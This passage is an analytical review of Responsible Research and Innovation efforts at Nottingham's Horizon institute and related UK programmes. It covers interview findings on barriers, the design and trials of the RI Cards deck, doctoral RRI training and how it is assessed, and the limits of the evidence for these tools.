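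Lack of time was a prominent complaint. One interviewee said that researchers get time for ethics forms because the forms are compulsory, whereas thinking about the outcomes of research is "not part of your job in a way". This is a problem for Horizon's funding rule, which required researchers to write about RRI but didn't guarantee them time to do it. Another interviewee described the RRI plan in a grant application as partly "funding driven", something to get right for the reviewers. The same person had once written such a plan without any training, using only web pages, and had to guess what RRI meant.

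Both case teams had included RRI because the funding calls required it, but they didn't know exactly what their universities expected or how those expectations related to the funder's principles. Collaboration with companies added to the difficulty, since companies and universities work to different timetables.

The timing of support mattered as well as the amount of time. In Horizon Digital Economy Research's *hoRRIzon 2.0*, the team concluded that projects needed help from the very start, and a project is easier to change before its staff and data are in place. The two cases only partly support this conclusion. The consumer team got useful ideas from an early workshop, but the counselling team had its workshop halfway through and still changed its scope.

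Stahl and colleagues also concluded that tools can start a discussion, but an experienced person needs to guide it. Portillo, Craigon and colleagues (2022) reached the same conclusion from the project in *Supporting Responsible Research and Innovation within a University-based digital research programme*. The conclusion is plausible, and the case teams valued the card sessions, but only the cards had a moderator, so the study can't separate the effect of the guidance from that of the tool. A better test would give the same cards to several teams and a moderator to only half of them.

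### The argument for the programme level

The limited effect on the case projects led Stahl and colleagues to ask whether a single project was the right place for RRI. A 12-month project usually continues earlier work and leads to later bids, often with the same staff, so people make many of the important decisions before it starts or after it ends. A university lasts much longer, but the people who write its policies typically know little about any one field. Stahl and colleagues argue that much of the support should come from the level in between, such as a research programme. They give five reasons:

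1. **Interpretation:** a programme can turn general policies into specific expectations for its field. One of the two programmes, for example, required each internal proposal to identify RRI activities.
2. **Training and tools:** it can provide material that suits its subject, as the Moral-IT cards suit computing.
3. **Time:** it can pay for anticipation, reflection and work with stakeholders before a project officially begins and after it ends.
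4. **Partners:** it can maintain relationships with companies and public groups for years, which makes it easier to settle questions such as access to data.
5. **Careers:** it can help people to develop professionally as specialists in RRI.

These are good reasons, and the third addresses the main complaint in the interviews. But they mostly concern what a programme could do, with examples from Horizon and the TAS Hub, and Stahl and colleagues did not measure the results. Both case projects already belonged to programmes that required RRI and brought in outside partners at the proposal stage, yet their members were still short of time and unsure what their universities and funders expected. Programmes may need to provide more support, or such support may not solve the problem. The study had no projects outside such programmes for comparison.

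The sample was also small, and the two teams had volunteered for extra work on RRI, so they were probably keener on it than their colleagues. If enthusiasts can't find the time, other researchers are unlikely to, which makes the barriers more convincing. But the teams' enthusiasm may also have led them to see more benefit in RRI than their colleagues would, so the evidence for the benefits is weaker.

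The interviewees' recommendations fit the argument only loosely. They mostly asked their institutions and funders for clearer expectations, more time, and rewards such as prizes. One suggested that a colleague could spend a quarter of their time running RRI sessions, perhaps for a whole faculty. Stahl and colleagues think most of these tasks belong at the middle level, which in their broadest definition includes faculties and departments. A faculty may suit some of the tasks better than a programme, because a programme can close when its grant runs out, as Horizon did.

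Stahl and colleagues were also studying their own programme, and several of the researchers they worked with became co-authors of the article. They wanted to strengthen RRI at Horizon and say they never claimed to be detached observers. They compare their approach to action research, in which researchers deliberately try to change the setting they study. They set up the advisory group to encourage criticism. They also gave the transcripts to a team member who hadn't been at the interviews and didn't know who the speakers were.

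These precautions reduce the risk that the team read its own views into the transcripts. They do less to reduce the risk that interviewees held back because they were speaking to a colleague. Still, the interviewees criticised their institutions, and a team that only wanted to promote its work would be unlikely to have published the remark about "little immediate impact".

### European findings and Horizon's next steps

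A much larger study found similar barriers in Horizon 2020, the European Union's research funding programme from 2014 to 2020, which is unrelated to the Nottingham institute. For *Challenges in the implementation of responsible research and innovation across Horizon 2020*, Tabarés, Loeber and colleagues (2022) analysed policy documents and held 112 interviews across eight of the programme's 19 funding lines. Most of these lines had no meaningful or systematic RRI. As in Nottingham, people lacked resources and guidance, and many didn't know what RRI meant.

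The European interviewees also reported open resistance, which Horizon's interviewees did not. In the basic research funding line, one person saw RRI as a burden that took up application space better used to show scientific excellence. One interviewee from nuclear research wanted to keep the public out of technical problems. Colleagues on a food project reacted to RRI as if someone had accused them of being irresponsible until then. Horizon's 14 interviewees worked in programmes where RRI was already normal, so their views are a poor guide to how researchers elsewhere would react.

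The European results give some support to the programme-level argument. RRI went furthest in the food line, where it appeared in the programme's aims, its calls for proposals and the criteria for judging proposals. However, researchers in this field were already used to working with farmers and companies, so the rules may be only part of the reason. In the line for countries with weaker research systems, the programme documents included a general statement about RRI, but the calls didn't mention RRI and many project coordinators had never heard of it.

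A programme therefore has to do more than endorse RRI. Tabarés and colleagues recommend evaluation criteria backed by training and resources, though they accept that compulsory criteria could encourage box-ticking. The comparison with Horizon is loose, since some of the EU lines had budgets of several billion euros, while Stahl and colleagues had in mind programmes of up to about £5 million.

From April 2022, in hoRRIzon 2.0, Horizon's team ran "kick-start" sessions for researchers who were still developing their ideas, and Horizon added more specific prompts about RRI to its internal proposal form. The team also admitted that it had involved members of the public mainly as research participants, and planned short activities at festivals and similar events where people could discuss the research itself. It began testing a new deck of cards that project teams could use to assess their own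 RRI and decide what to work on first.

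## Trials of the card deck and of training, and their wider use

The new deck became the Responsible Innovation Prompts and Practice Cards, or RI Cards. Virginia Portillo, Chris Greenhalgh and Peter Craigon, all of Nottingham, and Carolyn Ten Holter, an Oxford researcher who also works with ORBIT, described its design and first trial. They made it for researchers who accept RRI in principle but have little time for it and don't know where to start.

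### From grid to cards

Portillo, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) Prompts and Practice Cards*, found that the card decks then available often took one or two hours to use. Some came with fixed scenarios or covered only one aspect of a project, and others gave no practical directions. The team set four requirements for its own deck:

1. It should have few enough cards for an activity of 20 to 60 minutes.
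2. Each card should have one distinct central idea.
3. Together, the cards should cover a broad range of RRI, including subjects that people might otherwise overlook.
4. Users should get something practical out of it immediately.

The first and third requirements conflict, because every extra subject makes the deck longer. An advisory group also asked the team to justify its choice of cards. Using one card for each of the sixteen cells in the AREA 4P grid provided a justification. The team gave each card a short title, moved the grid's questions for that cell onto it, and then reworded or reassigned the questions until each card made sense on its own. It also made sure the deck reflected the European Commission's six "keys" of RRI: ethics, science education, gender equality, open access, governance and public engagement.

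Two cells have two cards each. "Socially Desirable" and "Sustainable" share the cell for anticipating a product's effects, and "Training" and "Science Education" share the cell for acting on people. The team kept these cards separate because it feared that users would neglect one half of a merged card. Keeping them separate brought the deck to 18 concept cards.

Each card has questions, called "prompts", above a short list of "practices", which are examples of things a team could do. Five further cards, titled "Can you agree?", help a group set priorities. The practices and the extra cards partly answer the objection that the grid lists worries without a method or an order of work, though the group must still choose the order itself.

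### A card and a half-hour session

Suppose a team is building a speaker that reminds older people to take their medicine, and the team picks up the "Socially Desirable" card. To consider whether society will want the product, the team could write the scenarios that ORBIT recommends. In one, the speaker lets someone live at home for two more years. In another, the person's children visit less often because they can check the speaker's log from work. The second scenario gives the team a reason to ask older people who should see the log.

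ORBIT also recommends checking whether a product fits existing norms and customs. This is a poor test of desirability by itself, because a harmful product can fit them and a useful one may break them.

A group can go through all 18 cards in 20 to 30 minutes. This leaves less than two minutes per card, which is enough to notice a neglected subject but not to work out what to do about it. In most of the early sessions, one or two researchers who knew the cards led the discussion. The group either considered how relevant particular cards were or chose priorities, from the whole deck or from each of its four suits, which match the four AREA activities. One user from industry described sorting the cards into piles such as "high priority" and "already doing". After setting priorities, a group can choose a practice to carry out from those listed on its top few cards.

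Horizon also turned the deck into a game for its advisory board, whose members included people from Microsoft and the BBC. As Horizon describes it, players picked a coloured magnetic object, drew a random card from the matching suit, and wrote a word or comment about their current project on a sticky note. They wrote about subjects such as underrepresented voices, sustainability, and the time and resources that RRI needs. The random draw helps because people can't go straight to the card they find most comfortable.

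### The first twelve sessions

The first public version, numbered 2.1, came out in August 2022. Portillo and colleagues report twelve sessions using it, online or in person, with an average of 14 people each. Most participants worked on trustworthy autonomous systems or on uses of personal data.

People who tried the deck liked it, and many asked for a printed copy. Most of the concepts seemed clear and relevant to them, and several research projects used the cards to identify priorities. First-year computing postgraduates used them to prepare the RRI action plans that their PhD proposals required. The cards led many of these students to consider things they hadn't thought of before, such as risks in how they would carry out their research or regular sessions to reflect on it.

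Users also criticised some of the cards, finding "Research Conduct", "Training" and "Open Science" self-evident, "Science Education" irrelevant and "Shaping Policy" too narrow. Some thought the title "Hard to reach" was inappropriate. Others wanted larger titles for online use, a blank card for anything the deck had missed, or 16 cards to match the grid.

The complaint that science education is irrelevant is hard to interpret. The team gave the subject its own card because people might neglect it, so the complaint could mean either that the card is unnecessary or that users do neglect the subject. The article doesn't say how many people made each remark, which might have helped to decide between these readings.

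With help from researchers, students and industrial partners, the team released version 3.1 in June 2023 and a more polished version 3.1.1 that November. The current deck has 16 core cards, plus supporting cards that explain RRI and suggest activities. The team hoped these would help people use the deck without a facilitator. The team also replaced "RRI" in the title with "Responsible Innovation", a term it considered less tied to one policy.

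Portillo and colleagues call the deck effective, based on their experience so far. They draw on comments from users, the facilitators' own observations and advice from colleagues. This is good evidence that people enjoyed the sessions and found new things to discuss, but not that their projects turned out differently, because nobody followed the projects up or compared them with similar projects that hadn't used the cards. One later user told Horizon that the cards had "helped me to identify unintended consequences", which the user could now guard against. Of the published comments, this is the closest to a report of a changed design, but the user doesn't name the project or the change.

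Portillo and colleagues write that using the cards, or any other tool, does not mean that RRI can be considered "done". They present the deck as a way to start discussion and planning, and the trial does not support a stronger claim.

Better evidence might come from Cardographer, the open-source web platform the team used to produce the cards. According to Horizon's *HoRRIzon 3.0*, Cardographer also puts decks on people's phones and connects to Miro, an online whiteboard, where it can save the position of every card for later analysis. Saved boards from many sessions would show which cards groups regularly choose and which they ignore. Researchers would still have to follow up with the projects to learn whether anyone acted on the choices.

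### Training doctoral students

Doctoral training matters for RRI because students are still deciding what to research and how. EPSRC already required its doctoral centres to provide RRI training. It asked the next round of centres for a "formal, assessable" programme of coursework covering subjects such as RRI, which raised the question of how to assess RRI training. Ten Holter, Stahl and Jirotka (2023) found in *Built in, not bolted on* that the centres differed greatly in how far they had made RRI part of their organisation.

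*Assessing responsible innovation training* (Stahl, Aicardi and colleagues, 2023) is an editorial in which teachers from ORBIT and several universities describe their own courses. Only ORBIT's example includes survey figures. By then, ORBIT had given its one-day foundation workshop to about 2,000 doctoral students and supervisors at 28 centres. Participants learn about the AREA framework, work on a case in groups and present their solution. Students can then assess their own project with an online tool and draw up an action plan.

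ORBIT asked participants how far they agreed with five statements before and after the workshop:

- They could confidently define RRI.
- They knew EPSRC's AREA framework.
- They could confidently apply it to their own work.
- They could confidently deal with an ethical concern on a research project.
- They were likely to apply RRI practices to their own research.

ORBIT's staff conclude from the answers that participants felt they understood RRI better and were more capable of using it. They admit that nobody checked these self-ratings against a more objective measure.

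Low response rates are a further problem. Between 2019 and 2023 ORBIT received 270 responses before workshops and 149 afterwards, so at least 121 of the people who answered the first survey did not answer the second. If people who were bored or unconvinced were more likely to skip the second survey, the average would rise even if nobody had changed their mind. Even the 270 responses to the first survey represent only about 13% of the 2,000 participants.

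The statements are also easy to agree with, since anyone who has just spent a day hearing about the AREA framework should feel that they know it better. The last statement is the most useful, but it measures only an intention. ORBIT's staff suggested meeting participants and their supervisors 6 to 12 months later to discuss what the participants had done. This would be far more useful than collecting another few hundred questionnaires, though the staff expected it to be hard to organise.

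Horizon's doctoral centre teaches RRI in a seven-month first-year module, with sessions lasting from two hours to a full day. Students use the RI Cards and the Moral-IT cards, and two RRI researchers hold "clinics" where they comment on each student's plans. Over the year, students write three increasingly detailed versions of their PhD proposal, which must explain how RRI applies to the project and what they will do about it. They submit the last version for their first-year review.

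The module also includes an "ethical hackathon", an idea that began in the Oxford-led framework project. Unlike an ordinary hackathon, where teams write software against the clock, it involves no coding. A typical task is to design a responsible social network. Teams first discuss controversial systems, such as the algorithm behind England's A-level results in 2020. Then they work out how their platform would handle misinformation, hate speech and excessive data collection, and how it would cover its costs. Helena Webb and Liz Dowthwaite, who run the event, found that it works best when teams mix technical and non-technical students. Removing the programming also helped, since people tend to code alone.

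Craigon and Portillo, who wrote the account of the centre, are uneasy about grading RRI. They argue that society, not academics, should decide what is socially desirable, so marking RRI inside a university could widen the gap that RRI is supposed to close. This is a fair objection to marking students' values, but it applies much less to checking whether students did what they had planned. Craigon and Portillo themselves suggest assessing RRI at each annual review and including reflections on it in the thesis.

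Two other doctoral centres described in the article already did something similar. Their students wrote an RRI plan of up to three pages, revised it every year after a discussion with a specialist, and were to attach the final version to their thesis. The yearly versions leave a record of what changed and when. But no cohort had finished by 2023, and the specialist found the work time-consuming. She also doubted that someone who didn't know the students' field could give them useful comments.

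Students may not be free to carry out their plans. Teachers at University College London note that most of the people they train are those with the least power to change anything. Students whose supervisors practised RRI were keener on it and often followed their example, so training supervisors may do more good than improving the students' course.

### Teaching with stories

Horizon and the TAS Hub also tried fiction in the EduRRI Toolkit, which contains two short stories about imaginary technologies, one involving AI, with discussion questions. Students can, for example, criticise the story as written. Efpraxia Zamani, Anna-Maria Piskopani and Elvira Perez Vallejos made it. Horizon's *hoRRIzon 3.0* dates the toolkit's release to April 2025, after a series of storytelling workshops.

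Three focus groups of doctoral students and researchers tested the stories and found them an engaging way to learn about RRI. In a comment on Horizon's *hoRRIzon projects* poster, a workshop participant said the stories were useful for thinking about how different groups might receive research. A story can make readers care about a character who has to live with a technology, which a grid of questions can't easily do. But the focus groups tested whether people liked learning this way, and nobody has compared the stories with a lecture or the cards.

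### How this compares with other RRI teaching

The same gap appears across the field. Griesdoorn, Kroesen and Vermaas (2026) reviewed 17 peer-reviewed studies in *An exploratory thematic review of the emerging field of RRI education*. Fourteen reported success in fitting RRI to a particular subject or place and 12 in encouraging reflection, but only six had managed to build RRI into an institution. Most of the studies emphasised reflection without tracing any clear change in what people did afterwards.

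In one of the studies, biotechnology PhD students felt that a course had changed their outlook, but many struggled to say what they had learned or to use it in their daily work. A survey on the last afternoon of the course would probably have suggested that it was a success.

The review supports Horizon's decision to fit its teaching to each student's project, but this support isn't fully independent, because the 17 studies include the 2023 editorial on training and an earlier article on hoRRIzon, and little other UK work. The studies also range from school science lessons to citizens' panels and a philosophical argument about nanomedicine, so "14 out of 17" is not a success rate for courses.

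Griesdoorn and colleagues think the underlying problem is that RRI is vaguely defined. In their account, teachers who can't say exactly what RRI is produce inconsistent courses and assessments. Universities then give RRI little support, and nobody funds the work that would make the definition clearer. They propose using the philosophy of science to break this cycle.

Twelve of the studies reported problems with definitions, though this doesn't prove that the definitions caused the other problems. The Nottingham and ORBIT courses suggest that clear definitions aren't enough. Both teach a specific framework, but their teachers still can't say whether it changes research. To find out, they would need time and money to follow up with the people they taught.

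### How far the cards and courses have spread

Horizon's *A Celebration of 15 Years* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the team had distributed over 350 printed decks, in countries including the United States, Brazil, Colombia, India and Australia, and had used the cards at more than 50 events. Horizon gave the same figure for events when it had distributed only 150 decks, so the true number is probably higher. Neither count measures how often people have used the decks they took home.

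Horizon and the TAS Hub reviewed their RRI work through a survey and a workshop, and found that the cards and other resources had not reached everyone. Respondents thought that requiring RRI in every proposal had made it a more normal part of research. But some didn't know what support was available, and others felt it had little to do with their work. Horizon suggests that the wider range of disciplines in the TAS Hub may explain this, which would mean that a general deck has limits even within a programme that promotes it.

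The number of people ORBIT has trained is harder to establish. In its profile on the course website Udemy, ORBIT claims to have trained over 6,000 academic and industrial researchers at 32 institutions, but on its own site it claims only "thousands of PhD candidates". The 2,000 people in the 2023 editorial had all taken one workshop, so 6,000 across all courses and later years is possible, but ORBIT publishes no breakdown. In *Responsible Research and Innovation training, built for you*, ORBIT tells doctoral centres that its courses will give them something concrete to report to EPSRC. It now offers training to businesses too, citing the EU AI Act's requirement that their staff understand AI.

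RAi UK hosts an online RRI toolkit that grew out of Horizon's and the TAS Hub's work, and Portillo coordinates RAi UK's activities on RRI and on equality, diversity and inclusion. The cards also featured at a RAi UK hackathon in Delhi for young women entering AI. RAi UK funds Responsible Innovation Advantage in Knowledge Exchange (RAKE), a Nottingham project on RRI in knowledge exchange between universities and other organisations. The project planned to use the cards with the standards body IEEE and BRAID, a research programme that brings the arts and humanities into responsible AI. Work with companies would be a harder test of the cards than a doctoral seminar, because acting on a card may mean delaying or giving up a product.

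The work continues at Nottingham through Responsible Digital Futures, a network that the team set up during hoRRIzon 2.0. The School of Computer Science has since recognised it as a research group, but it will still need money for the people who run the sessions.
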